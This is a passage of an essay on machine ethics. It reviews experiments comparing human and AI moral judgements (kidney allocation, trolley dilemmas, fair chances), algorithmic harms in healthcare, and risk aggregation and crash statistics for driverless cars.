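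Even without a coin, people's answers varied more than the models' did. In the first experiment, about 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.24% to 6.19% of the models' answers. A critic could object that this compares many people with one model asked many times, and that one person would probably repeat their own answers too. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would in practice use the same model repeatedly, so that model's tendencies would decide every case.

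That is a fair reply, but consistency has some value in allocation. If two patients are alike in every relevant way, a hospital shouldn't treat them differently just because the model's answer varied. Flipping a coin makes most sense when two patients have equally strong claims, and a hospital could apply that rule consistently.

The researchers then trained four smaller models on choices by 132 people, using 30 from each person and keeping ten for testing. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 77% of the test choices, up from 58% before training. When flipping a coin was a third option, its accuracy rose from 45% to 66%. A simple decision tree trained on the same choices did about as well. After training, the models flipped coins more often, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

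The people in these experiments had already accepted that there was only one kidney, so scarcity can't explain why they disagreed with the models. It is less clear whether they would keep their views after careful thought. They were answering short hypothetical questions and mostly came from Western countries, and a transplant doctor might refuse to consider some of the features, such as a patient's future working hours. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may answer differently. The study is presented as a test of the models' values, not as a proposal to use them to allocate kidneys.

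### Predicting when care should end

US health insurers face lawsuits over predictions about real patients. In November 2023, the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. Both patients had Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of the public insurance that mainly covers people over 65. The lawsuit alleges that the company used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care, for example in a nursing home, after leaving hospital. The company then allegedly stopped paying around the predicted date, even when the patients' own doctors said they needed care for longer.

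The plaintiffs claim that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. This doesn't mean that the same share of predictions were wrong, because very few patients appeal and those who do may have the strongest cases. UnitedHealth denies using the program to make coverage decisions and describes it as a guide for planning care.

In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. He did not decide whether the allegations were true. Humana, another large insurer, faces a similar lawsuit.

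If the allegations are right, an accurate program could still have produced bad decisions. Suppose four similar patients need 10, 12, 14 and 32 days of care. Their average is 17 days, so a program that predicts 17 for each of them is right on average. An insurer that stops paying on day 17 leaves the fourth patient without 15 days of necessary care. The prediction may help a hospital plan its beds, but an insurer that uses it as a limit treats the extra days that slower patients need as unnecessary.

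Patients and their doctors would reject a machine's choice to end a patient's stay early, and a shortage would only sometimes change their minds. A doctor might agree to it if a sicker patient needed the bed. An insurer that ends the stay to save money can't justify it the same way unless it shows that the money paid for someone else's care.

### Measuring need by cost

An older American case shows how a shortage can make a bad measure worse. Many US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so some systems used software to find the patients who would need the most care by predicting how much each patient's care would cost.

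In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same level of need, partly because Black patients had worse access to care, so the software predicted lower costs for them. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those the software automatically selected, from 17.7% to 46.5%.

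The goal was misspecified, and it is hard to think of anyone who would defend the resulting choices once they understood them. Doctors, patients and the health systems that bought the software all wanted the places to go to the sickest people. The error was more serious because places were limited, so each one given to a healthier patient with higher predicted costs was one that a sicker patient didn't get.

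The researchers contacted the software's developer, which confirmed the result on its own national data. Together they tested a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, and it reduced their measure of the bias by 84%.

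## What do people judge on reflection, and do they hold machines to the same standard?

Psychologists can find out whether people reject a machine's choice by describing it to them and asking. Most of their experiments use scenarios about runaway trains or unavoidable crashes, and in many of them a separate group judges a human who makes the same choice. People usually answer within minutes in an online survey, so these experiments measure first reactions better than considered judgements.

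### A repairman, a robot and its engineers

Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 American adults about a mine train that has lost its brakes and steering with four miners on board. If nobody acts, it will crash into a wall and kill all four. Switching it onto a side rail would save them but kill a miner standing there.

Each participant read one of four versions, in which either a human repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" was beside the switch. Some of those who read about the robot were also told that the company's engineers had programmed it, and they judged either the robot or the engineers. All participants said whether switching the train (or programming the robot to switch it) was permissible and whether it should be done.

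| Who participants judged | Permissible | Should be done |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its engineers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Chen and Xie use these versions to distinguish three possible targets for designers. A machine could do what people think a human should do in its place, what they think a machine should do, or what they think designers should program a machine to do. Much research on aligning AI with human values assumes that the standard is what a human should do. If the three targets differ, designers face a moral choice between them.

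People held the human and the robot to about the same standard. More people said that the robot should switch the train than said the human should, but a gap that large would appear about one time in seven even if people judged the two alike. Mentioning the engineers lowered approval of the robot by about 9 points when people were asked what was permissible and 10 points when they were asked what it should do. Both drops are statistically significant. Chen and Xie conclude that people apply stricter moral rules once they can see the human design behind a machine.

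The comparison between the engineers and the repairman is less certain. Approval was about 8 points lower for the engineers on both questions, though most participants in every version wanted the train switched. That is about the smallest difference the experiment could distinguish from chance with roughly 250 people per version, and Chen and Xie say that neither result reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. The experiment therefore suggests, but does not establish, that people judge programmers more strictly than someone acting on the spot.

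Chen and Xie suggest that participants may have felt the engineers were turning a tragic exception into a standing rule, or may have objected to giving a machine this kind of decision at all. When a language model sorted participants' written comments by theme, the complaint that robots lack moral agency was the main theme for 7.6% of those judging the robot and 12.4% of those judging the robot with its engineers mentioned, but only 5.6% of those judging the engineers. An objection to delegation might explain why people disapproved more of the programmed robot, but it doesn't explain very well why they disapproved of the engineers.

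That leaves the standing rule, which would be a problem for designers who adopt Thoma's high-level framing. She argues that someone who settles many cases at once has good reason to maximise expected value, whereas these participants may have become less willing to save the greater number when they thought about programming. But nobody told them how many trains the rule would cover, and the dilemma involves no risk, since each option has a certain result. Participants disagreed about whether to kill one person to save four, which doesn't show how cautious they would be about uncertain harm.

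Of the 715 people who said that the train should be switched, 89 also said that switching it was impermissible. Some may have misread a question. Others may have believed that saving four lives overrides the rule against killing but that the act remains wrong, which is how Chen and Xie interpret giving both answers. Researchers who asked only about permissibility would count all 89 as rejecting a choice that they said should be made.

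### Do people want machines to save the greater number?

The mine train dilemma comes from the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, who began comparing human and robot repairmen in 2015. Their early results suggested that people expect robots, more than humans, to sacrifice one person to save several. But according to Chen and Xie, Malle's group reported in 2025 that across thirteen studies people held humans and robots to similar norms in such dilemmas, though they blamed humans less than robots for doing nothing. Perhaps people sympathise with a person who can't bring themselves to kill, but not with a robot that fails to act.

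Experiments in China had equally unstable results. *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* (Hedrih, 2023) describes three by Yuyan Zhang and colleagues, all with undergraduates. In the first, 195 students read about a human or an AI that either diverted a trolley, killing one person instead of five, or let it run on. They rated the human's decision as more moral than the AI's in both cases. In the second, 194 students read about a human or an AI pushing someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley. They disapproved of the push and rated the human and the AI similarly. In the third, another 236 students read both dilemmas, and the difference in moral ratings disappeared even for the first dilemma. But they still found the AI's action in that dilemma less permissible and more blameworthy than the human's.

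The double standard for humans and machines is probably small, because it appeared in one experiment but not in another by the same team, with similar students and the same trolley problem. Wording and the choice of rating scale may affect people's judgements about as much as whether the agent is a machine.

### Fair chances or better outcomes

People seem to hold machines to a different standard when the choice is how to share a scarce resource. Chen and Xie report that, in experiments by Markus Kneer and Juri Viehoff (2025), participants more often said that an AI should choose fairness over the greatest total welfare than that a human should. Kneer and Viehoff observed that such differences are unlikely to appear in standard trolley cases, because most people favour saving the greater number whoever decides.

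*Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs* (2026) shows how strong the wish for fairness can be, though it covers only human decision-makers. In one experiment, an emergency dispatcher has one ambulance for two simultaneous accidents. Each driver will be paralysed from the waist down unless treated in time. At the second accident, another person is also hurt. The dispatcher can choose where to send the ambulance or flip a coin to decide.

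When the other person had only a bruised ankle, about half of the participants wanted a coin flip. When that person would otherwise lose a finger, about 60% wanted the ambulance to go there, and about a third still wanted a coin flip. Concern about fairness nearly vanished when the driver at the second accident was the one who would also lose the finger. Almost everyone sent the ambulance to that driver, who had the greater need.

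Over 100 such pairs of accidents, the ambulance saves 100 drivers from paralysis whichever accidents the dispatcher chooses. Always sending it to the second accident also saves 100 fingers, while flipping a coin saves about 50. A machine that minimised total injury would never flip the coin, even if the two accidents differed by only a single bruise. About half of these participants would have wanted it to flip the coin.

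This conflict doesn't depend on attitudes to risk, since the dispatcher knows what will happen at each accident. People also seem willing to let a large enough benefit decide between victims whose claims they consider equal. In another experiment, 207 participants decided where to shoot down a drone that would kill five civilians wherever it fell. When one of the possible sites was a landmark building, 82% chose a site outright rather than flipping a coin, compared with 46% when only a beautiful garden was at stake. In both versions, more than 91% said that the two groups of civilians had equally strong claims.

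Dickerson and colleagues found that people allocating kidneys were similarly willing to leave the decision to chance. If Kneer and Viehoff's result holds more widely, a designer can't assume that people will accept more maximising from a machine than from a doctor or dispatcher, and in allocation they may want less of it from the machine.

### Higher demands and harsher blame

Most of the harm that machines do comes from mistakes, not dilemmas. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) reviews evidence that people generally demand fewer mistakes from machines than from humans, but also misjudge how many mistakes humans make. A representative sample of Germans thought that human experts are wrong 20% to 30% of the time when they predict loan defaults or reoffending, which is probably an underestimate. The same people wanted machines to be wrong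 less than 10% of the time.

The bias is stronger for driving. In a representative sample of American drivers, the median respondent claimed to be in the safest quarter and estimated that two-thirds of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they do. Suppose that a fleet of driverless cars halves crashes. This driver would think the cars crash one and a half times as often as drivers like themselves, because 50 of every 100 crashes remain instead of 33. They could reject the fleet because they overestimate how safely they drive, without holding machines to a higher moral standard. Rawls's competent judge knows the facts, so a rejection that rests on this mistake isn't a considered judgement.

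People blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash, and they judge the crash as more severe. But when a semi-autonomous car and its driver both fail to avoid a pedestrian, people usually blame the driver more. Bonnefon and colleagues say the reason isn't yet clear. The second finding suggests that in cases like Uber's crash in Tempe, people will tend to blame the distracted human in the car and excuse the system she was supposed to watch.

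People are also less outraged when a machine discriminates than when a human does. *How Humans Judge Machines*, a book based on dozens of experiments in the United States, explains such differences by proposing that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. A manager may discriminate on purpose, but few people suspect hiring software of malice.

If this is right, designers will find it harder to defend an endorsed divergence. In the lane case, the best defence of changing lanes is that it reduces the expected number of deaths. That defence relies on what the designers intended and what they knew beforehand, but someone who judges the car by its outcome will focus on the two passengers who died.

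People rate machines more favourably when the machines only enforce rules that people have already agreed on. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which people rated AI above humans in this role, largely because they didn't suspect it of ulterior motives. An AI that checks a clothing company's suppliers for child labour, for example, has no bonus at stake. In the study that compared the two roles directly, participants were less keen on AI that made the moral decisions itself. A driverless car has both roles. It follows the rule about school buses, but its designers have to decide for themselves how much room it should leave a cyclist.

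One machine's bad behaviour also affects what people think of other machines. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports experiments in which an AI's immoral act lowered people's moral opinion of AIs in general. When a human assistant did the same, people thought less of human assistants but not of humans in general. Generalising from one machine is reasonable if the others run the same software, since every car in a fleet would probably have made the same choice, but a car driving past a school bus is a much weaker reason to distrust a nursebot.

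### What the Moral Machine measured

The largest collection of judgements about machines comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors saw pictures of a driverless car that couldn't stop and chose which of two groups it should kill. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Their strength varied between regions. The preference for the young, for instance, was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

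The survey showed that researchers could study machine ethics on a very large scale, and many later experiments borrowed its format. But visitors had to judge strangers by features, such as age, that a car might not detect. They could also answer quickly and had no uncertainty to weigh, so their answers weren't judgements made on reflection.

Researchers can test which answers would survive further thought by changing one survey condition at a time. Some have made the outcomes uncertain, and others have asked people to think longer, discuss the case or ignore their own interests.

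### Adding risk

*How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, by Björn Meder and colleagues (2019), is the closest test of Thoma's guess about the lane case. It reports two experiments with more than 1,600 people. In the scenarios, a driverless car could stay in its lane and brake, or swerve, and either could lead to a collision with another road user. The researchers told only some participants how likely each collision was.

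Participants' preferences changed considerably with the stated probabilities. Yet they tended to regard staying in lane and braking as a reasonable default, even when it didn't minimise expected harm. This supports Thoma's prediction that many people would stay in lane, but gives less support to her explanation, since a dislike of swerving would produce the same answers.

The second experiment described collisions that had already happened. Learning the result affected people's opinion of a car that had swerved more than their opinion of one that had stayed in its lane. This is a problem for a manufacturer whose car swerves, because many people would have preferred it to stay in its lane, and those who had no strong view may turn against the choice if it ends badly.

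In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl (2024) studied ordinary driving instead of imminent crashes. In a representative survey in Germany, participants used an interactive picture to show how a driverless car should position itself among other road users. Their choices differed significantly from those that would minimize collisions, and they were willing to accept some extra risk as passengers to protect others. This is similar to the overtaking case, where the path with the fewest expected injuries puts all the risk on the cyclist. Many people seem to care about who bears a risk as well as its size, even when the outcomes are uncertain.

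### More time and more discussion

Giving people time to think doesn't move all their judgements in one direction. Darius-Aurel Frank and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, found that people who deliberated about crash dilemmas were more willing to sacrifice a pedestrian to save the car's passenger than people who answered intuitively. In the research by Ng, Luke and Gawronski, thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms. The studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other, but neither supports the common idea that careful thought always leads to saving the greater number.

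Longer thought can also reveal that a person has no settled view. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) is based on interviews in which people explained who should receive a kidney. Some changed their minds, and some lacked confidence in their decisions. A survey that records one click per case would have missed both the changes and the doubts.

Discussion has a clearer effect, though it may not last. Anita Keshmirian and colleagues (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, had groups of four or five people judge moral dilemmas privately, then together, and then privately again. None of the dilemmas required an artificial agent. The groups were more willing to accept breaking a moral rule for the greater good than their members were in private, both before and after the discussion. If the discussion had persuaded people with better arguments,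 we would expect more of the change to remain in their later private answers. The researchers suggest that deciding together reduces the stress of breaking a rule.

This matters for companies because committees design machines. Engineers may sincerely agree in a meeting that a car should accept a certain risk, and some of them may feel differently that evening. It isn't obvious which view is more considered. The engineers heard more arguments in the meeting, but deciding as a group also made an unpleasant decision feel easier.

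### Not knowing who one will be

Self-interest distorts judgements about machines as it does other judgements. *When AI is fairer than humans* (Miazek and Bocian, 2025) builds on earlier evidence that people tend to call an outcome fair when it benefits them. Frank and colleagues likewise found that, in car crash scenarios, people tried to save whichever person they imagined themselves to be, the passenger or the pedestrian.

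Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing which position they will occupy, is meant to remove this bias. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman, 2019) tested it in seven experiments with more than 6,000 people. Participants first said what they would want if they were equally likely to be any of the people affected by a dilemma, then judged an ordinary version of the same dilemma. They were more likely to favour saving the greater number than people who had not done the exercise, including when they chose a policy for driverless cars.

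The reasoning matches the version of the rescue case in which nobody yet knows which accident they will be in. When a car can save either nine pedestrians or its one passenger, a person equally likely to be any of the ten has a 90% chance of survival if the car saves the pedestrians and a 10% chance if it saves the passenger.

The veil can also make people less likely to favour the greatest total. Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI* describes five studies, with 2,508 participants, that used it to look for people's considered views on AI. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group. Those who didn't know their own position in the group were more likely than the others to prioritise helping the worst-off member over maximising the group's total. They also cited fairness more often to explain their choices, and their attitudes to risk didn't adequately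 account for the result.

These findings are consistent because the stakes differ. When everybody either lives or dies, the option that saves the most people also gives each person the best chance of surviving. When people can end up with more or less, helping the worst-off may reduce the total, and someone behind the veil can still think it worthwhile. Suppose an assistant can add 6 units to the income of the richest of four people or 3 to the poorest. Someone equally likely to be any of the four gains 1.5 units on average from the first policy and 0.75 from the second, so helping the poorest halves their expected gain. The veil therefore doesn't make people risk-neutral, and a designer can't assume that an impartial public would endorse the highest total in every field.

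The studies of AI assistants also tested whether participants' choices were stable, which is rare. Participants later learned their position and could choose again. Those who had first chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep their principle, even when changing it would have benefited them. A judgement that people keep despite a good reason to abandon it is closer to what Rawls had in mind than a single choice.

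The veil removes self-interest, but it also tells people to treat the question as a gamble over their own position, which some would say is the wrong way to think about killing a bystander. Rawls's 1951 conditions excluded any judgement that a person reached by consciously applying a principle, and an answer calculated from one's chance of survival comes close to that. In wide reflective equilibrium, the veil counts as one argument for choosing the better total outcome. Huang and colleagues showed that many people find this argument persuasive, but not that those who still disagree have failed to think it through.

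### One patient or ten thousand

None of these experiments on machines tested the central disagreement directly by asking participants to judge a risky choice first as a single encounter and then as a policy for thousands of encounters with the same odds. Chen and Xie come closest by suggesting that programming turns an exception into a rule, but they varied who was responsible and did not state the number of cases.

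An older experiment did compare the two. In *Discrepancy between Medical Decisions for Individual Patients and for Groups* (1990), Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky described the same medical problem to doctors as affecting either one patient or a group of similar patients. Doctors who considered one patient were more likely to order an additional test. Their choice was much like the nursebot's, with a test in place of a call. The result suggests that the conflict between Thoma's two framings is real, and that trained professionals feel it in their own field as well as in philosophers' examples.

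We can't tell from this result which answer is the considered one. Doctors thinking about one patient may forget that tests use up money and staff that others need, while those thinking about a group may overlook what a missed diagnosis would mean for an individual. Different doctors saw different versions in the experiment, so no one had to reconcile them.

A better test would show the same people both versions of the nursebot's choice, with the odds and totals, and point out any conflict between their answers. They could then discuss it, hear the best arguments on each side, and answer again a week later. If most people dropped their objection to the robot's silence after seeing the totals, the designers would have a strong reply to anyone who called that silence a divergence from considered human judgement. If most kept the objection and accepted the worse total, the designers could no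 longer dismiss it as a first reaction.

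## Do better total results justify choices that people reject case by case?

A driver who stays in lane out of caution adds 0.001 to the expected number of deaths, and most drivers will face that choice no more than once or twice. A manufacturer that builds the same caution into its cars adds that amount in every such encounter, or 100 expected deaths over 100,000 encounters. The manufacturer is still responsible for choosing a rule if it copies cautious drivers, and that rule also kills people. Designers who expect one rule to kill 300 people and another to kill 200 need a very good reason to pick the first. This is the best argument for accepting endorsed divergences, and it depends on how reliably many small advantages add up to a better total.

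### One choice, made many times

Thoma supposes that someone must settle 100 of the rescue centre's choices at once, giving the same answer each time. The result of one rescue doesn't affect the chances of another. Sending the team to Accident 1 every time saves exactly 100 people. Sending it to Accident 2 every time saves 150 on average, and saves fewer than 100 only if the team fails in at least 67 of its 100 attempts. Thoma puts the chance of this at under 0.5%. A more precise figure is about 0.04%, or one in 2,300.

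The lane choice takes more repetitions because deaths are rare. Over 100,000 encounters, cars that always stay in lane kill 300 people on average, and cars that always change lanes kill 200. Thoma puts the chance that staying kills fewer than 250 people at less than 0.1%, and the chance that changing kills more than 250 at about 0.7%. The second figure is right, but the first should be about 0.14%, which doesn't affect her argument. If one fleet always stayed and another always changed, the chance that the lane-changing fleet killed more people would be about one in 11,000.

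Thoma concludes that choosing the safe option for the whole series would be unreasonably cautious, and with these numbers it is hard to disagree.

### How many repetitions are enough?

Repetition helps because good and bad luck partly cancel out. The expected advantage of the better option grows in proportion to the number of cases, while the spread of the total (its standard deviation) grows only with the square root of that number. This gives a rough formula for how many cases it takes before the better option has a 99% chance of coming out ahead:

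Cases needed = (2.33 × spread per case ÷ advantage per case)²

The 50% rescue has an advantage of 0.5 lives and a spread of 1.5, so about 50 cases are enough. The lane choice has an advantage of 0.001 lives and a spread of about 0.084, so it takes about 38,000 cases. The harder version of the rescue, with a 34% chance of saving three people, has an advantage of 0.02 lives and a spread of about 1.42, so it takes about 27,000.

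The table shows how likely it is that gambling every time saves fewer people than the certain rescue:

| Number of rescues | 50% chance of saving three | 34% chance of saving three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 66% |
| 10 | 17% | 54% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 46% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 33% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 8% |
| 27,000 | practically zero | 1% |

Over 100 rescues with a 34% chance of success, the gamble saves 102 people on average, but it does worse than the certain option about 46% of the time. A rescue centre is unlikely to meet this exact choice 27,000 times, so its designers can't say that neutrality is virtually certain to save more people in cases like this.

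They could reply that the centre makes other kinds of choice too, such as which roads to take, when to call a helicopter and where to station its teams, and that small advantages in all of these add up. That is a fair reply to someone who wants caution everywhere. But a designer could be neutral in the ordinary choices and cautious in the rare 34% ones, and would lose only about two lives per 100 of those rare choices.

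The number of repetitions matters for individuals as well as designers. Thoma notes that someone who faces a risky choice very often may have reason to be risk neutral, and that her own examples are rare, high-stakes choices. In this respect, a nurse who decides thousands of times in a career whether a symptom warrants a call is closer to the designers of the nursebot than a driver is to the designers of a car.

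### When one fault decides everything

These calculations all assume that the rescues succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that every rescue at Accident 2 relies on the same software, which has a 50% chance of containing a fault that makes them all fail. Repetition then doesn't reduce the risk, because designers who send the team to Accident 2 a hundred times have a 50% chance of saving 300 people and a 50% chance of saving nobody.

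Gambling still averages 150 rescues, so a designer who cares only about expected value will gamble. But Thoma argued for neutrality because it almost certainly gives a better total, which isn't true here. If a coordinator may reasonably prefer one certain rescue to an even chance of three, a designer may reasonably prefer 100 certain rescues to an even chance of 300.

Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. If any two rescues have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that they always succeed or fail together, then n rescues provide as much protection from bad luck as this many independent ones:

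Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, 100 rescues are worth about nine independent ones. A million would be worth fewer than ten.

Designers can also get a probability wrong for the whole fleet. In Thoma's example, changing lanes is the better choice only while the chance of a fatal crash with the car behind is below 0.15%. Suppose the cars slightly underestimate the speed of approaching traffic, and the real chance is 0.2% rather than 0.1%. Changing lanes 100,000 times would then kill 400 people on average, against 300 for staying, and so many repetitions would make it more than 99% certain that changing lanes kills more people than staying.

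Cars that run the same software make the same mistakes, as when one Waymo update led cars in different cities to drive past stopped school buses. Designers should therefore base their confidence in the total results more on how well they have checked the estimates that all the cars use than on how many encounters they expect.

### Samuelson's bet

In a 1963 article, *Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Paul Samuelson described a bet he had offered some colleagues. A coin toss would win them $200 or lose them $100. One colleague refused the single bet but said he would take 100 of them.

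Samuelson thought this was a mistake. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single bet no matter how much he had already won or lost. After 99 tosses, he would refuse the hundredth. Knowing this in advance, he should treat the 99th as the last, and so refuse that one too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier toss, so he should turn down the whole series.

Thoma's rescue choice is the same bet that Samuelson offered his colleague, with one life in place of each $100. Going to Accident 2 saves either two more people than the certain rescue or one fewer. Samuelson's colleague would therefore have the same probability, about 0.04%, of losing money on 100 bets.

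Samuelson also warned against thinking that more bets make a gambler safer. A gambler can lose $100 on one bet and $10,000 on 100, and the spread of the total rises from $150 to $1,500. Only the chance of losing money overall falls. An insurer reduces its risk by dividing it among more people, not by taking on more risks of the same size.

The proof only applies to someone who would refuse the bet at every level of wealth the series might take him to. It may not cover the colleague, who might have been happy to risk $100 once he was $2,000 ahead. It is still a problem for anyone who wants to be cautious about lives in each case and neutral about risk in the total, because the hundredth rescue matters as much as the first. Thoma replies that in her examples different people hold the two attitudes.

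That defence is harder to accept for an engineer who both works on the cars and rides in them, because the engineer holds both judgements and has to give one up. They could reject the series because they refuse the single gamble, or accept each gamble because they accept the series. For the 50% rescue, most people would find rejecting the series much harder than accepting each gamble. For the 34% rescue, 100 gambles aren't very attractive either, so the series gives people little reason to change their minds about the single case.

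### What crash records show

At least one company's driverless cars have driven enough miles for researchers to check whether they reduce crashes overall, as promised. The main independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares about 50 million driverless miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024 with about 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same places. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. TechSpot gives the rates behind the first figure as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

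In Phoenix, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate. It was 35% lower in San Francisco but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Waymo's newer figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer in which someone was seriously hurt or killed. It had about three of these serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate.

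Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for the general driving population. They were 90% lower than for drivers of newer cars with modern safety features, so older human-driven cars are unlikely to explain much of the difference.

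The comparisons have several limits:

- **Mileage.** Waymo supplies its mileage voluntarily, and IIHS had to rely on it. Other companies don't publish theirs, so nobody can calculate their crash rates in the same way.
- **Reporting.** Companies report tiny bumps that people would ignore. IIHS therefore had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would report, and kept only 22% of 736.
- **Baseline.** The human figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A car can beat this average and still drive worse than a sober person who is paying attention.
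- **Roads.** Waymo's figures leave out freeways, where California barred its cars after they repeatedly entered roadworks.

Many driverless cars also have nobody inside to get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of the driverless cars in crashes had no passenger. In one comparison, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which airbags deploy are down by 82%.

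Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate in the United States at 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have three or four fatal crashes over the whole distance Waymo has driven. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistical comparison.

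Waymo's results don't carry over to other companies either. Boshouwers, in *Tesla's Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers*, reports a press estimate based on nine crashes in about 500,000 miles in Austin, which happened even with safety monitors in the cars. Nine crashes is a small sample, and the human rate used for comparison included a rough adjustment for unreported accidents. But the estimate is at least a reason not to assume that all driverless cars share the same technology and safety record.

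With these reservations, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than the average human driver.

### From the whole system to one choice

Even if a company's driverless cars have 82% fewer injury crashes, it doesn't follow that people should accept the choices they dislike. Most of the benefit could come from replacing drivers who drink, text or fall asleep. The cars would keep that benefit if their designers programmed them to leave more room for cyclists.

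Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path also made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. These results suggest that driverless cars keep their distance and judge turns well, but they can't show whether any particular trade-off between two people's safety was right.

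Testing a disputed choice would require comparing two versions of the same car, one with the rule and one without it. In the invented example of overtaking a cyclist, passing close caused six serious injuries per 10 million overtakings and the middle path caused seven. A company would need roughly 500 million overtakings under each rule to expect a difference of that size to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. So when designers say that a disputed choice gives a better total, they are normally relying on their own model of the risks.

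The overall record is more relevant to whether people should accept a machine with unfixed faults. Waymo cites a study by the research institute RAND, which modelled the introduction of driverless cars and found that releasing them when they were only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That is a reason to tolerate some malfunctions temporarily. Designers who defend a choice as correct need a different argument, because they intend the machine to keep making that choice.

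### Who bears the risk?

A total can improve while some people become worse off. If a fleet injured fewer passengers but more cyclists, the cyclists could reasonably object to paying for other people's safety. Waymo's own figures for crashes with injuries give some reassurance:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
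| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |

All of these groups do better than they would with human drivers, although the improvement is much smaller for rear-end crashes. The figures are per mile, so more traffic could cancel some of the benefit. But if cars like these replaced human drivers, traffic would have to grow about sevenfold before cyclists suffered more injuries than they do now.

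Some people can still be worse off when the average improves. Cyclists might be safer overall but in more danger on one narrow road, and a citywide total wouldn't show it.

Some philosophers think that adding up harms is the wrong method. Under contractualism, the moral theory that T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an action is right only if it can be justified to each person it affects. A contractualist compares complaints one by one, which means that many small complaints don't add up to a large one.

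This theory supports the human choice in Thoma's rescue case but not in the lane case. In the lane case, the person at the roadside has a 0.3% chance of dying if the car stays in its lane, and each of the two passengers has a 0.1% chance if it changes lanes. The person at the roadside has the strongest complaint, so the car should change lanes, as a neutral car would. In the rescue case, the person at Accident 1 loses a certain rescue if the team goes elsewhere, while each person at Accident 2 loses only a 50% chance of rescue. The person at Accident 1 has the strongest complaint, so the team should go to Accident 1.

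So one reason to reject the neutral centre's choice has nothing to do with caution. Repeating the choice doesn't weaken this reason, because each new call has its own person at Accident 1.

### Giving everyone a chance

People may also have a claim to a fair chance, which would explain why many participants in the ambulance experiment wanted a coin flip. Thoma sets this problem aside to concentrate on attitudes to risk, and assumes that the rescue centre can't choose at random.

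If it could, the number of lives lost to fairness would be easy to calculate. In her earlier talk, Thoma mentions that a random choice could give all four people a one-in-three chance of survival. The centre would go to Accident 1 a third of the time and to Accident 2 the rest. This would save 1.33 people per call on average, compared with 1.5 if the centre always went to Accident 2. Over 100 calls, equal chances would mean about 17 more deaths. In the 34% version, each person would have about a 25.4% chance, and only about half a life would be lost on average over 100 calls. Even someone who usually cares about totals might accept that loss.

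A defender of the neutral policy could say that it is already fair. If nobody knows which accident they will have, a lottery would lower everyone's chance of survival from 37.5% to 33.3%. It would be odd to make everyone worse off for the sake of fairness.

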